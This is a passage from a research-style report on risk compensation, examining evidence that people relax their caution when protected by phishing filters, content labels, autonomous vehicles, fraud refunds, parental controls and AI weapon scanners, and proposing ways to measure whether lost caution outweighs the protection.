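In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) tested the rarity effect by varying how often attacks arrived. Participants did simulated office work with 300 emails containing sensitive personal information. Attacks made up 1, 5 or 20 percent of the emails, or 3, 15 or 60 per person. Participants could download attachments, upload their own and reply, or report the message as suspicious. According to *A Survey on Human and Personality Vulnerability Assessment in Cyber-security* (2021), participants had brief training and knew the study was about phishing, but not how many attacks to expect.

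Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1 percent rate. Accuracy fell along a logarithmic curve, so each halving of the attack rate lowered it by about the same amount. Sawyer and Hancock call this a "prevalence paradox", because the better the automatic defence works, the worse people become at catching what it misses. They point out that an attacker could exploit the effect by sending fewer attacks.

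Part of this response is sensible. Suppose an email comes from an odd address of a kind that is 20 times as common in phishing as in genuine mail. If a fifth of all emails are phishing, there is an 83 percent chance that this one is too. If only one email in a hundred is phishing, the chance is 17 percent. A well-informed person who wanted to get through their work could therefore report the email in the first case and answer it in the second. But people might also get worse at telling phishing from genuine mail when they rarely see phishing.

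The experiment had only about 30 participants, all students. If they were split evenly between the three rates, the result at 1 percent rests on about 30 attacks. Wei (2023), in *An Exploration of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection*, tried to reproduce it with real emails, and more of them, at rates of 1, 3, 5 and 20 percent. The groups did not differ significantly in how many attacks they missed, how well they told phishing from genuine mail, or how much evidence they needed before calling an email phishing. A study of rare events can easily miss a real difference, so this does not disprove the effect, but the effect is not established for email.

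If the effect is real, many laboratory studies overstate how well people spot phishing. *The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load*, for example, acknowledges that half of the emails in its detection task were phishing, far more than in an ordinary inbox. Its participants also knew the purpose of the research and had unlimited time to decide.

Sawyer and Hancock's experiment does not completely separate the effect of rare attacks from the effect of trust in the system. Participants who saw almost no attacks could have concluded that the system was safe and so relaxed. Kaspersky's *Phishing psychology* (2019) reports that the researchers proposed growing trust in the system as a possible explanation. A cleaner test would keep the number of attacks the same and change only what people believe about the filter. Kaspersky, which sells phishing tests, recommends sending employees an occasional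 imitation attack to keep them alert. The follow-up by Lain and colleagues gives this some support because reminders reduced repeat failures, but it did not vary how often people received tests.

Neither mechanism can easily make a good filter harmful overall. In the 15-month experiment, employees who saw no warnings did something dangerous in response to about 7.6 percent of the test emails. Suppose people without a filter would fall for the same share of attacks. A filter that blocks more than 92.4 percent of attacks would then reduce the number that succeed, even if people fell for every one that got through, because fewer than 7.6 percent would get through.

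This limit depends on the starting figure, and the employees in the experiment already had a filter. People facing constant attacks might be much more careful. If they fell for only 2 percent of them, the filter would have to block 98 percent to guarantee a benefit. The calculation also assumes that attackers do not send more messages or save their most damaging ones for the routes that still work.

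### What people conclude when a detector stays silent

According to *APOLLO* (Desolda, Greco and Viganò, 2024), many email systems typically remove obvious phishing attacks and show a warning on less certain cases, for instance messages with a 60 to 95 percent chance of being phishing. The remaining messages arrive without a warning, so users cannot tell whether an unmarked message is almost certainly genuine or just below the threshold for a warning.

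Warnings reduce clicks on the emails that carry them. Lain and colleagues put a short warning on the test emails for a third of the employees, a detailed one for another third and none for the rest. Employees clicked 3,964 times without a warning, 1,427 times with the short one and 1,289 times with the detailed one, and the difference between the two warnings was not significant.

However, each employee in the warning groups saw a warning on every test email, so the experiment cannot show whether people who expect warnings become less careful with the phishing that a detector misses. Its results do allow an estimate of how large that effect would have to be to cancel out the benefit of the warnings. The short warning cut dangerous actions from about 7.6 to 2.5 percent of emails. If a detector flagged half of all phishing emails, the benefit would disappear once people fell for 12.7 percent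 of the unflagged ones, up from 7.6. If it flagged only a fifth, a rise to about 8.9 percent would be enough.

How much people relax depends partly on how they learn what a detector can do. In two experiments published in 2018, Chen and colleagues varied the reliability of a phishing detector and how people learned about it. Feedback on their decisions brought both people's stated trust and their behaviour closer to the detector's real reliability, while a written description affected only their stated trust. A bank or an IT department that publishes a failure rate may therefore not make people more careful, and customers and employees seldom get feedback on the messages they judged correctly.

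Walton College's *Phishing for Billions When Accuracy Isn't Enough* describes experiments in which people relied too little on anti-phishing tools, even when researchers made the tools 100 percent accurate. People overrated their own ability to spot scams and wanted to know how a tool worked before they followed its advice. If most users ignore such tools, they are unlikely to become careless because of them.

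But a person can ignore a tool's warnings and still rely on the tool when it gives none. For example, a bank customer who is sure that an investment is genuine may dismiss the bank's warning as a false alarm, yet take the lack of a warning on another payment as confirmation that the payee is honest. If an experiment measures only how often people obey warnings, this customer will appear to distrust the tool, and researchers will miss the reliance.

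Newer tools use language models, the technology behind chatbots, to explain their warnings. APOLLO, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o, classified 97 percent of emails correctly, or 99 percent with extra information about the links in them. Desolda and colleagues then asked 20 people to compare its explanations with a human-written warning and the warnings in three web browsers. People could find APOLLO's explanations more understandable, interesting and trustworthy than the other warnings. Greater trust is useful when the tool flags an email, but it could also make people more willing to trust emails the tool does not flag, which the study did not examine.

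For *ScamGPT-J*, Tan, See and Kok (2024) trained a language model on scam conversations in messaging apps to predict what a scammer would say next. The user compares the prediction with the message that actually arrives, and the tool scores their similarity. It is meant for victims who would reject a plain warning but may convince themselves that they are being scammed when they see the scammer following a script. Tan and colleagues mention cases in which bank employees failed to talk customers out of sending money to probable scammers.

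Tan and colleagues conclude that the tool can significantly help protect people. It involves the user in the judgement, which should leave less room for blind reliance than a tool that only gives a yes or no. But it gives a score after every message, and users could take a low score as an all-clear. A scammer with a new script might get low scores because the model had never seen that script, and would then look more trustworthy than if the victim had no tool.

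These experiments counted clicks, passwords, correct classifications and expressions of trust, not money lost. An employee who types a password into a test page has made a mistake that could cost the company a lot or nothing, depending on its other checks. But a bank customer who sends a large transfer to a fraudster has usually passed the last check. The offset ratio for clicks may therefore differ considerably from the ratio for losses.

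### Labels on some headlines and images

In 2020 Pennycook and colleagues published two experiments that directly tested how people judge false headlines without a warning when other false headlines carry one. In the first, which had 5,271 participants, warnings made the labelled headlines seem somewhat less accurate but made the unlabelled ones seem more accurate than they did to people who saw no labels. The researchers call this increase the implied truth effect, because readers seem to assume that somebody has checked the unlabelled headlines and found nothing wrong.

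In the other experiment, 1,568 people said which headlines they would consider sharing on social media. One group saw no labels, a second saw warnings on some of the false headlines, and a third saw those warnings plus labels confirming some of the true headlines.

| Labels shown | Would share false headlines with a warning | Would share false headlines without a warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 29.8% |
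| Warnings only | 16.1% | 36.2% |
| Warnings and confirmations | 13.7% | 26.9% |

A warning reduced sharing by 13.7 percentage points, while leaving a false headline unlabelled increased it by 6.4 points. If half of all false headlines carry a warning, the offset ratio is about 0.47, so labelling still reduces sharing overall. If fewer than about a third carry one, and both effects stay the same size, people will share more false headlines than they would with no labels.

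The effects should shrink, though, if readers know how few headlines anyone has checked. Suppose half of all headlines are false. If half of the false ones are labelled, the chance that an unlabelled headline is false drops from 50 to 33 percent, and readers are right to trust it more. If only a tenth are labelled, the chance drops only to 47 percent, so sparse labelling is dangerous mainly when readers think it is thorough.

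Labelling some true headlines as confirmed removed the problem, probably because readers could then tell that nobody had checked the unlabelled ones. A detector could similarly mark the messages it could not assess. However, the participants were answering an online survey, and people scrolling through a social media feed may not notice which posts lack a label.

Labels on AI-generated images identify where an image came from but don't show whether the claim beside it is true. Höltervennhoff and colleagues tested the effect of these labels in 2025 with more than 1,300 people in the United States and the European Union. Participants were more sceptical of claims beside images labelled as AI-generated, whether the claims were true or false. When labels were in use, participants also found false claims more credible if the image beside them was human-made and therefore unlabelled.

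Those readers could be right that the image was not AI-generated, but they were wrong to treat a genuine photograph as evidence for whatever the caption said, because the photograph might come from another year or another country. Even a perfect detector that labelled every AI-generated image would not fix this. The misplaced trust is a form of spillover, because the label was never designed to catch misleading captions.

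## Surveys and incident reports on reliance on AI protection

Surveys can show what people believe about a protection and what they say they do, but they rarely show whether the protection caused the behaviour. A parent who uses a content filter and seldom checks the child's screen may check less because of the filter, or may have installed it because they had no time to check. People also predict their own behaviour badly, and few like to admit that they are careless with their money or their children.

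Incident reports have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. They record real harm, but usually contain little about what the victim believed beforehand.

### Pedestrians who expect the car to stop

For *Predicting pedestrians' intention to cross the road in front of automated vehicles* (2022), Zhao and colleagues asked 493 people in Australia whether they would cross the road in several risky situations, in front of either an automated vehicle or a car with a human driver. They based the questionnaire on the theory of planned behaviour, in which a person's intention to do something depends on their attitude to it, whether they think other people would approve, and how easy they expect it to be.

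Ye and colleagues report that people were more willing to cross in front of an autonomous vehicle (AV) than a human-driven one, but only in some situations. People also trusted AVs more than human drivers and thought crossing in front of AVs was less risky. Trust helped predict who intended to cross, while age and gender made almost no difference after accounting for attitude and trust.

Risk compensation requires beliefs like these, which the people Hulse surveyed in Greenwich did not hold. They expected AVs to be about as dangerous for pedestrians as ordinary vehicles. Neither group had much experience with AVs. Hardly anyone in Australia could have encountered a driverless car on the street by 2022, so most respondents were predicting how they would treat a vehicle they knew only from descriptions.

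Bold people may also expect more of AVs. Ye and colleagues describe a 2017 American survey of 482 people by Deb and colleagues, in which those who often made mistakes or behaved aggressively as pedestrians felt more confident about crossing in front of AVs. Such people probably take risks in front of every kind of car, so a link between confidence in AVs and risky crossing can appear even if AVs have not changed anyone's behavior. The Australian comparison avoids most of this problem, because general boldness should make people more willing to cross in front of both kinds of vehicle.

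Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2025), in *It's just another car driving*, interviewed 52 people in American cities who regularly met driverless cars on the road. Nineteen mentioned being more cautious around the cars, 17 mentioned waiting for them to pass, and 15 mentioned keeping a greater distance. Ten mentioned taking advantage of them, for instance by cutting in front of them or stepping into the road. Opinion was evenly divided, with 19 people expressing trust in the cars' abilities and 19 expressing distrust. (Some people did both.)

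One interviewee would probably not cross in front of an autonomous vehicle at all. Another found it "really fun to play with them" and would wait until the last second before stepping off the kerb to make a car stop. That person was watching the car closely, but a last-second step leaves it very little room to brake.

The counts are only a rough guide to how common each response is. An interviewee who did not mention taking advantage of the cars may still have done it. The interviewers asked people to describe encounters where they had felt unsafe, which may have brought caution to mind. Seven of the 52 interviewees came from an online forum about self-driving cars, and robotaxis were much rarer when the interviews took place, before May 2024.

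Still, the interviews suggest that AVs make some people more careful and others less careful, and an average can hide the resulting danger. Suppose ten pedestrians each create one dangerous situation a year. If nine of them create half as many around AVs and the tenth creates ten times as many, the total rises from 10 to 14.5, even though a survey would correctly show that most of them had become more cautious.

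### What bank customers believe

The Payment Systems Regulator oversees Britain's payment networks. In January 2025, 87 percent of the 2,462 adults surveyed for its *Consumer Research 2024-2025* (2025) felt that their money was secure when they made payments, and only 2 percent disagreed. The question did not separate the possible reasons for feeling secure, so a customer might have been thinking of the bank's fraud software, a password, the chance of a refund, or never having had a problem. Only 22 percent reported having had a payment blocked, which is one of the few ways that customers notice screening.

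The researchers also found that people choose how to pay quickly and mostly out of habit. They care most about ease for small purchases and protection for expensive ones, where 42 percent prefer a credit card, which they expect to cover them if something goes wrong. One participant explained that "the bank sees it as their money" and would want it back. Choosing the card is itself a precaution, although someone who relies on it might look less closely at the seller.

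The customer's own caution matters most in authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending the money themselves. The bank can't look for signs of a stolen password, because the real customer is making the payment. In the Payment Systems Regulator's *APP Fraud Survey 2025* (2025), conducted that August, 83 percent of British adults agreed that they would accept slight payment delays in return for protection. This stated willingness does not show how many would pause to check a payee if the bank did not make them wait.

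The same survey asked whether people were confident of a refund if they sent money to a fraudster. Overall, 27 percent of adults were, rising to 39 percent among recent victims and 53 percent among people who had already received a refund. In the Payment Systems Regulator's *One year on impact of APP reimbursement on victims*, half of refunded victims trusted their bank more than before, compared with about a third of other victims.

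It is harder to tell whether these people became careless. The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP Fraud Survey* (2024), carried out before refunds became compulsory, concluded that refunded victims had become more vigilant. MLex's *Very few consumers are aware of UK fraud-reimbursement rules, regulator finds* (2025) reports that 65 percent of them said they had, and the regulator took this as a sign that refunds do not make people complacent.

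That conclusion requires a comparison with victims who got nothing back. Fraud is frightening and probably makes most victims more careful, whether or not the bank repays them. In the 2024 survey, 70 percent of all victims had become hesitant about buying from places they did not recognise. Refunded victims could be more careful than before the fraud but less careful than they would have been without the refund. The survey gives a faint sign of this, as 36 percent of all victims tended to avoid new ways of managing their money, compared with 42 percent of those who had not been refunded. But avoiding a useful new service is hardly a worthwhile precaution, so the refund may just have spared people needless anxiety.

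We also learn little from a vigilant victim about the large majority of customers, who have never had the fright of losing money.

### Britain's compulsory refunds

Since 7 October 2024, British banks and other payment firms have had to refund most victims of authorised push payment (APP) fraud, up to £85,000 per claim. The sender's bank and the recipient's bank each pay half. Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud* reports that some banks had warned that the rule would make customers less careful about sending money.

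When customers are careless because they expect a refund, that is moral hazard, and the regulator could deal with it in the refund rules by leaving customers with some of the loss. Banks may deduct up to £100 from each claim, and they may refuse to pay a customer who ignored warnings or otherwise fell short of the "consumer standard of caution". Neither exception applies if the customer was vulnerable in a way that affected their ability to protect themselves. Rules like these could not correct a customer's overestimate of how well the bank's software detects fraud.

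Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, covers the first year. The monthly value of APP scams, adjusted for seasonal patterns, was about 21 percent lower than in 2023, a drop of £73 million a year. The number of scam payments fell from about 39,600 to 34,700 a month. The evaluation found no evidence that customers had become less cautious.

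This is less reassuring than it sounds. The main evidence is that banks rejected only about 4 percent of claims, or 3 percent by value, because the customer had not been careful enough. But banks told the evaluators that the caution standard was hard to use even when they thought a customer had been careless, so the low rejection rate may reflect the difficulty of using the standard more than how careful customers were.

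The fall in losses does not settle the matter either, because the refund rule also made banks pay for scams they failed to stop, and many improved their screening with payment holds, better monitoring and more warnings. If these changes cut the share of scam payments that got through by 40 percent, a 21 percent fall in losses would mean that customers had attempted about 32 percent more such payments, an offset ratio of nearly 0.5. The same fall could also have come from a 21 percent improvement in screening and no change in what customers did. The rule applied to every firm at once, so Frontier Economics had no unaffected group of customers to help it tell these cases apart.

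Better evidence against widespread carelessness is that only 24 percent of people in a January 2025 survey had heard of the rule. If customers who knew about it took a fifth less care and nobody else changed, average care would fall by about 5 percent, which could easily go undetected in this kind of evaluation. The effect could grow as the rule becomes better known. But some people expect a refund without knowing of any rule. In the August survey, only 4 percent had definitely heard of the policy, yet 27 percent were confident of getting their money back.

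An older comparison also counts against a large effect. Before October 2024, many large banks had signed a voluntary code on refunds. In 2023 they returned 68 percent of the money their customers lost, while firms outside the code returned 17 percent. Average scam losses were almost four times lower on payments that the code covered, but they would probably have been higher if generous refunds made customers much more careless. The banks that signed may have had better controls, and fraudsters may have preferred to target other firms, so the comparison cannot rule out a modest loss of care.

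The number of scam payments rose again in the spring and summer of 2025, mostly in scams involving small sums, such as fake online sales. Carelessness encouraged by refunds is a poor explanation for the rise, since a bank that deducts £100 from each claim pays nothing for a loss under £100. Frontier Economics found some evidence that fraudsters were splitting a single scam into several smaller payments.

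Losses also grew where the rule does not apply. Personal customers' losses to scams that sent money abroad rose from about £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, and payments to fraudsters through cryptocurrency exchanges rose from roughly £59 million to £153 million. Fraudsters had good reason to move to routes that banks watched less closely, and crypto scams were already growing before the rule. Customers may also have been less careful because they assumed that every scam payment was covered, which would be spillover, but nobody asked the victims what they had assumed.

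### A small survey of migrants

Oluwasanya (2026), in *Evaluating AI-Enabled deception vulnerability amongst Sub-Saharan-Africa migrants*, surveyed 31 professionals, nearly all from Nigeria and most living in Britain or the United States. Trust in AI barely predicted how vulnerable they were to scams, but those who put more effort into checking suspicious messages scored as less vulnerable.

The question about trust asked whether people believed a chatbot's answer when it sounded confident, not whether they expected software to protect them, so the result is not evidence that trusting AI protection is harmless. The result on checking is also uninformative. Oluwasanya calculated the vulnerability score from worry about scams, having recently been a target, low confidence in spotting AI-generated content, and low effort in checking messages, so a person who checks more gets a lower score by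 definition. The survey did not measure whether anyone had lost money.

### Parents, filters and chatbots

The best-known studies of home content filters are by Andrew Przybylski and Victoria Nash of the Oxford Internet Institute. In 2017 they analysed interviews with 1,030 British children aged 12 to 15 and their parents or carers. The adults answered questions about filters, and the children answered questions about upsetting experiences online, such as contact from strangers or seeing something frightening. Przybylski and Nash found no convincing evidence that filters protected the children.

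They followed this in 2018 with a study of sexual material, using data on about 18,700 young people across Europe and another 1,004 in Britain. They estimated that 17 to 77 households would have to use a filter to keep one young person from seeing such material, a reduction of roughly 1 to 6 percentage points.

Relaxed supervision could explain why filters appear to do so little. If a filter blocks half of what would upset a child but the parent stops watching, the child may see as much upsetting material as before. But there are simpler explanations. Filters miss a lot, children use phones and friends' devices that the filter does not cover, and a parent may install a filter because the child has already seen something upsetting. In the last case, filters would look useless in a survey even if they worked well. Przybylski and Nash called for randomised trials, which could at least rule out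 that last explanation.

Recent surveys cover which protections families use more than what parents stop doing. In a 2025 survey by the Family Online Safety Institute, an American non-profit, about half of parents used parental controls on their child's tablet, and slightly fewer used them on a smartphone. Parents who use controls may be more anxious than average and may also supervise more closely, so simply comparing them with parents who don't could hide any relaxation that the controls cause.

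In September 2025 OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT that let a parent link their account to a teenager's, set hours when the chatbot is unavailable and turn off some features. The parent cannot normally read the conversations, but OpenAI may alert them if its systems and reviewers detect signs that the teenager might harm themselves. A parent who gets no alert could assume the teenager is fine, just as a bank customer might treat the lack of a warning as approval of a payment. OpenAI cautioned that the safeguards are not foolproof.

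Many parents cannot be relying on a chatbot's safety controls, because they do not know that their child uses one. In Pew Research Center surveys conducted in late 2025, 64 percent of American teenagers said they used chatbots, while only about half of parents thought their own teenager did. These parents may supervise too little, but more likely because they are unaware of the danger than because they trust the controls.

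Britain began requiring strict age checks on pornography sites in July 2025. In a YouGov poll soon afterwards, most adults supported the checks but doubted that they would keep under-18s off the sites. The poll did not cover supervision, but parents who share that doubt have little reason to supervise their children less. That could change if the checks come to seem reliable.

### Three tests for an incident

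News stories often present a failed AI system as proof that people trusted it too much. An incident is evidence of risk compensation by bystanders only if it passes three tests:

1. Somebody claimed that the system would protect people, or people had good reason to think so.
2. A bystander dropped a precaution because of it.
3. The harm came about because that precaution was missing.

In an ideal case, a customer who usually phones suppliers to confirm new bank details skips the call because the bank advertises its fraud screening, then loses money to a fake invoice that the call would have exposed. The second test is the hardest to pass because police and company reports seldom record what people would otherwise have done. An incident may fail it only because nobody asked the people involved.

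Many American schools have bought Evolv Technologies' walk-through scanners, which use AI to detect weapons. In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, accused the company of exaggerating how well the scanners detect weapons and ignore harmless items such as laptops. In its complaint, the agency cited an October 2022 case in which a student carried a seven-inch knife past a scanner and stabbed another student. Evolv agreed to stop making unsupported claims and to let some schools cancel their contracts.

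The case clearly passes the first test. It fails the second because there is no public evidence that the scanners led students to take less care, for instance by not reporting a threat. Schools might have cut back on bag searches, but a school that runs the scanners is an operator, not a bystander. Without a dropped precaution, the case also fails the third test. The scanner missed the knife, but a student at a school with no scanner would have been in the same danger.

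On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student at Antioch High School in Nashville shot dead a 16-year-old girl in the cafeteria, wounded another student and killed himself. The school used Omnilert software to scan its camera video for guns. The software raised no alarm, and the school district said the gun had not been visible enough to the cameras. The software later reacted to the guns of arriving police officers.

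This case only partly passes the first test, because software that searches video images cannot protect against a gun under a jacket. It fails the other two for the same reasons as the stabbing. The district installed Evolv scanners at the school afterwards, and might have done so sooner if it had not already bought the camera software. If so, the district's loss of caution may have contributed to the death, but the students had no say in the matter.

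Omnilert's software made the opposite mistake in October 2025 at Kenwood High School, near Baltimore, when it identified a student's empty crisp packet as a gun. Security staff reviewed and cancelled the alert, but the principal had not seen the cancellation and reported the alert to the school's police officer. Armed police then handcuffed the 16-year-old. The harm came from a false alarm and poor communication among the people handling it. The case fails the second and third tests because the student had not relaxed any precaution, even though people at the school trusted an alert too much.

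In the incident closest to this report's first example, a Waymo robotaxi hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica during the morning drop-off on 23 January 2026, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that the child ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV and that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact. The federal road safety agency opened an investigation.

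Waymo advertises its cars as safer for pedestrians, so the incident meets the first test. Trust in robotaxis might also encourage people to run out without looking. But children ran out from behind parked cars long before robotaxis existed, and this child may not have seen the Waymo, let alone recognised it and expected it to stop. To show that the incident meets the second test, investigators would need evidence that the child, or a supervising adult, would have been more careful if the approaching car had had a driver.

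## How to measure whether lost caution outweighs the protection

Injury counts depend on how often pedestrians step out dangerously and how often cars then fail to avoid them. These rates tend to change together when robotaxis arrive, so researchers have to measure them separately to learn whether people have become too careless.

### Separating the protection from the response

Suppose pedestrians make 10 unsafe entries per 1,000 crossings, where an unsafe entry is a step into the road so close to a car that someone will be hurt unless the car brakes or swerves. If human drivers fail to avoid the pedestrian in 20 percent of these cases, 2 people are injured per 1,000 crossings. (Real rates are far lower, but these keep the arithmetic simple.) If AVs that fail only 5 percent of the time replace those cars and pedestrians behave as before, injuries fall to 0.5. If pedestrians respond by making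 twice as many unsafe entries, injuries fall only to 1.

The effect of the protection with behaviour fixed is therefore 1.5 fewer injuries, the effect of the changed behaviour is 0.5 more, and their sum is 1.0 fewer. The offset ratio is 0.5 divided by 1.5, or one third. In general,

offset ratio = q₁ × (e₁ − e₀) / ((q₀ − q₁) × e₀)

where q is the failure rate, e is the number of unsafe entries, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after the protection arrives.

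A city that only counts injuries records 2.0 before the AVs arrive and 1.0 after. It cannot observe the 0.5 expected with the new cars and the old behaviour, because that combination never occurs. The counts would be the same if the AVs failed 10 percent of the time and pedestrians had not changed their behaviour, so any error in the assumed failure rate directly causes an error in the offset ratio.

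### Counting everyone exposed

The calculation changes if people also become bolder around ordinary cars. Suppose AVs make up a tenth of traffic, so 100 of every 1,000 crossings are in front of AVs, and unsafe entries in those crossings double, as in the calculation above.

| Unsafe entries before ordinary cars | Injuries involving AVs | Injuries involving ordinary cars | All injuries per 1,000 crossings |
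| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before AVs arrive | – | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Unchanged | 0.10 | 1.80 | 1.90 |
| Up 5.6 percent | 0.10 | 1.90 | 2.00 |
| Up 20 percent | 0.10 | 2.16 | 2.26 |

If injuries from crossing in front of ordinary cars rise by 20 percent, the city ends up with more injuries than it started with, even though each crossing in front of an AV is half as dangerous as before. The offset ratio is then about 2.7. A rise of about 5.6 percent is enough to cancel the gain from AVs.

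The usual safety statistic would not show this. With the 20 percent rise, ordinary cars injure 2.4 people per 1,000 crossings and AVs injure 1.0, so the AVs' advantage appears to grow from 50 to 58 percent even as the streets become more dangerous. Harm has to be measured across everyone exposed to the change in behaviour, including people hit by ordinary cars, rather than per AV mile.

The threshold depends on the share of AVs in traffic. When AVs make up 1 percent of traffic, a 0.5 percent rise in risk around ordinary cars cancels the benefit. When they make up half, it takes a 50 percent rise. But people are unlikely to form new habits from cars they rarely meet, so the worst period may come when AVs are familiar but still a minority.

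A citywide count also picks up changes unrelated to caution. In Streetsblog NYC (2026), Zipper warns that robotaxis could lead to so much more driving that crashes increase even if every self-driven mile is safer. If robotaxis halve injuries per mile but drive more than twice as many miles as the cars they replace, injuries rise even if everyone is as careful as before. Researchers therefore need to record how much people drive and walk as well as how many are hurt.

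### Varying protection and belief separately

An ideal experiment would change what the car does and what people believe about it independently. With the numbers above, it would produce four results:

| Injuries per 1,000 crossings | Car fails 20 percent of the time | Car fails 5 percent of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pedestrians expect an ordinary car | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Pedestrians expect a protective car | 4.0 | 1.0 |

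The relaxed behaviour adds 0.5 injuries when the protection is real and 2.0 when it is not. The offset ratio uses the 0.5. An experiment that measured lost caution only in front of ordinary cars would overstate the added injuries fourfold. However, 4.0 is the right figure for an outage or for a pedestrian who mistakes an ordinary car for a robotaxi.

Researchers cannot ethically obtain the 4.0 on a street, because they would have to tell people they were protected when they were not. Chassang, Snowberg and colleagues (2015), in *Accounting for Behavior in Treatment Effects*, propose a way to avoid a similar problem in medicine. They would randomly assign each participant a high or low chance of receiving a drug instead of a placebo, and tell participants their true chance but not which one they received. Participants with a higher chance should behave more like people who are sure they are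 being treated.

Chassang and colleagues applied the analysis to six existing antidepressant trials. Patients with a 65 to 70 percent chance of getting the drug dropped out less often than those with a 50 percent chance, so the stated odds seem to change behaviour. For one drug, paroxetine, a benefit appeared only among patients with the better odds. But the patients with different odds came from different trials, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

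A bank could tell one group of customers that they had a 90 percent chance of being covered by new screening software and tell another group 10 percent, then cover those shares of each group. Customers told 90 percent might stay a little more careful than customers who felt certain of coverage, so the trial could understate how much caution people lose when they feel protected. The tenth of that group left uncovered would also have relaxed without being protected, and the bank ought to repay their losses. If customers knew about the repayment in advance, the trial would also measure moral hazard.

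An ordinary blind trial, in which everyone has the same odds of getting the treatment, cannot measure risk compensation. Dunn and Glidden (2015) explain why in *Statistical issues in trials of preexposure prophylaxis*, which is about PrEP, the drugs that prevent HIV infection. People on the drug and people on the placebo hold the same beliefs about whether they are protected, so they take the same risks. The trial can therefore give a good estimate of the drug's protection with behaviour fixed.

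In *No Evidence of Sexual Risk Compensation in the iPrEx Trial*, Marcus and colleagues tried to estimate how believing they were protected changed participants' behavior by comparing them according to what they thought they were taking. Before taking any pills, those who would later think they were on the drug already had more partners for receptive anal sex than those who would think they were on placebo (12.8 against 7.7). Their condomless sex did not increase afterwards. If the researchers had asked only at the end, they could have mistaken this existing difference for an effect of belief. The analysis also left out 1,429 participants who did not guess, and nobody yet knew how well the drug worked, so even those who believed they were taking it had limited reason to take fewer precautions.

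### Hidden drivers and misleading signs

Another way to avoid endangering people is to keep the protection constant and change only what they believe. In "Wizard of Oz" studies, a person secretly drives a car that looks automated. *Analysis and Prediction of Pedestrian Crosswalk Behavior during Automated Vehicle Interactions* (2020) describes one in which pedestrians were less comfortable crossing in front of the supposedly automated car, and another in which they crossed much as they did in front of ordinary cars. Both studies kept speeds low for safety, which limits what we can infer from them about a car doing 30 mph.

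Jenness, Benedick and colleagues (2026), in *Conventional Vehicle Driver and Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Interactions*, used the method on Maryland highways in 2019. They made 48 trips in a Cadillac that had either no markings or large "self-driving" lettering, a pod on the roof and a sign reading "Automation ON" or "Automation OFF". On half the trips the driver steered by hand, and on the rest a driver-assistance system kept the car in its lane at the speed limit. They varied the markings and the driving style separately.

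Other drivers cut in closely in 13.5 percent of lane changes in front of the labelled car and 11.8 percent of those in front of the unlabelled one. The difference was not statistically significant, but the data are compatible with anything from about 16 percent fewer close cut-ins to 55 percent more, so they don't rule out a worrying loss of caution.

The label also made people stare. About 30 percent of passing drivers looked at the labelled car for more than two seconds, compared with 3 percent for the unlabelled one, and some took photographs. Comparing the two appearances therefore measures the effect of novelty as well as trust. The changeable sign partly solves this, because the car looked equally odd whether the sign said automation was on or off. Ten percent of following drivers tailgated when it said on and 14 percent when it said off, so if anything they were more careful behind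 a car they thought was driving itself.

The study still has two weaknesses. The person recording glances knew which sign was showing, and the hand-driven trips were up to 5 mph faster than the assisted ones, so the comparison of driving styles was partly a comparison of speeds.

A label may not change what people expect. *In the driver's mind* (2024) notes that drivers accepted shorter gaps in front of AVs in two studies that had told them how AVs behave, while studies that told them nothing found no significant difference. Its own overtaking experiment also told drivers nothing and found no difference. Researchers who find no effect of a label should therefore check whether it changed anyone's beliefs before concluding that belief does not matter.

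### Staged failures

Researchers can test whether people still check for themselves by making the protection fail on purpose, as in the Leeds trials, where the car showed its yielding light but drove on. This measures the share of people who would be in danger if the protection failed. Calculating total harm also requires knowing how often real failures happen and how often people get into dangerous situations.

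Researchers can cleanly measure only a person's reaction to the first AI failure they experience, because people are more suspicious afterwards. A researcher who wants 200 first reactions therefore needs 200 people, however many trials each completes.

In *Evaluating Pedestrian Risks in Shared Spaces Through Autonomous Vehicle Experiments*, Del Re, Certad and colleagues (2025) sent a small robot along a fixed track across the paths of 10 people who were answering trivia questions on their phones. The robot or the phone usually warned anyone about to walk in front of the robot, but the researchers randomly withheld some warnings. People stopped and let the robot pass in 18 percent of encounters with a warning and 3 percent of those without.

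The warning may have helped, or people may have come to depend on it and taken silence to mean the way was clear. Every participant had received warnings at some point, so the 3 percent does not measure how people behave when they have never had any. A second group that never received warnings would separate the two explanations.

Researchers can use simulation to study dangerous encounters that would be unethical to stage on a street. In *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model*, Wang, Dogar and colleagues (2026) combined two kinds of simulated pedestrian with two kinds of vehicle software and recorded collisions, crossings ahead of the car, near misses and hard braking. One kind of pedestrian followed simple rules, and the other imitated human perception and decisions, with differences between individuals. Unsafe encounters occurred only with certain individuals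 under certain conditions, so simulating only an average pedestrian would have missed them.

Researchers could use such a model to simulate as many encounters as they liked between a less cautious pedestrian and a car that won't protect them. But they would have to specify how much less cautious the pedestrian is, which they need to learn from real people.

### Staggered rollouts

If a protection reaches some people or places before others, those still waiting show what would have happened without it. Everyone knows whether they are protected, so the comparison measures the combined effect of the protection and people's response to it. Kapoor and Magesan made this comparison using Toronto's countdown timers, but it wasn't possible with Britain's refund rule.

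Dunn and Glidden consider the PROUD trial the best evidence up to 2015 on PrEP and risk compensation. The trial randomly assigned 275 men to start PrEP immediately and 269 to start after a year. Five men in the first group and 21 in the second were infected with HIV. After a year, the groups reported similar numbers of partners, although slightly more of the men on PrEP reported receptive sex without a condom with ten or more partners. Other sexually transmitted infections were also slightly more common among the men on PrEP (57 percent versus 50 percent), but that difference disappeared after adjusting for how often each man was tested.

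A blind trial estimates the protection with behaviour fixed, while a staggered trial estimates the combined effect of the protection and the changed behaviour. The difference between the two estimates is the effect of the changed behaviour, provided the participants in both trials are alike and use the protection equally well. Those conditions may not hold. Trials of PrEP recruited people already at high risk. Dunn and Glidden note that men who always used condoms were not eligible, so the trials left out the men with the most caution to lose.

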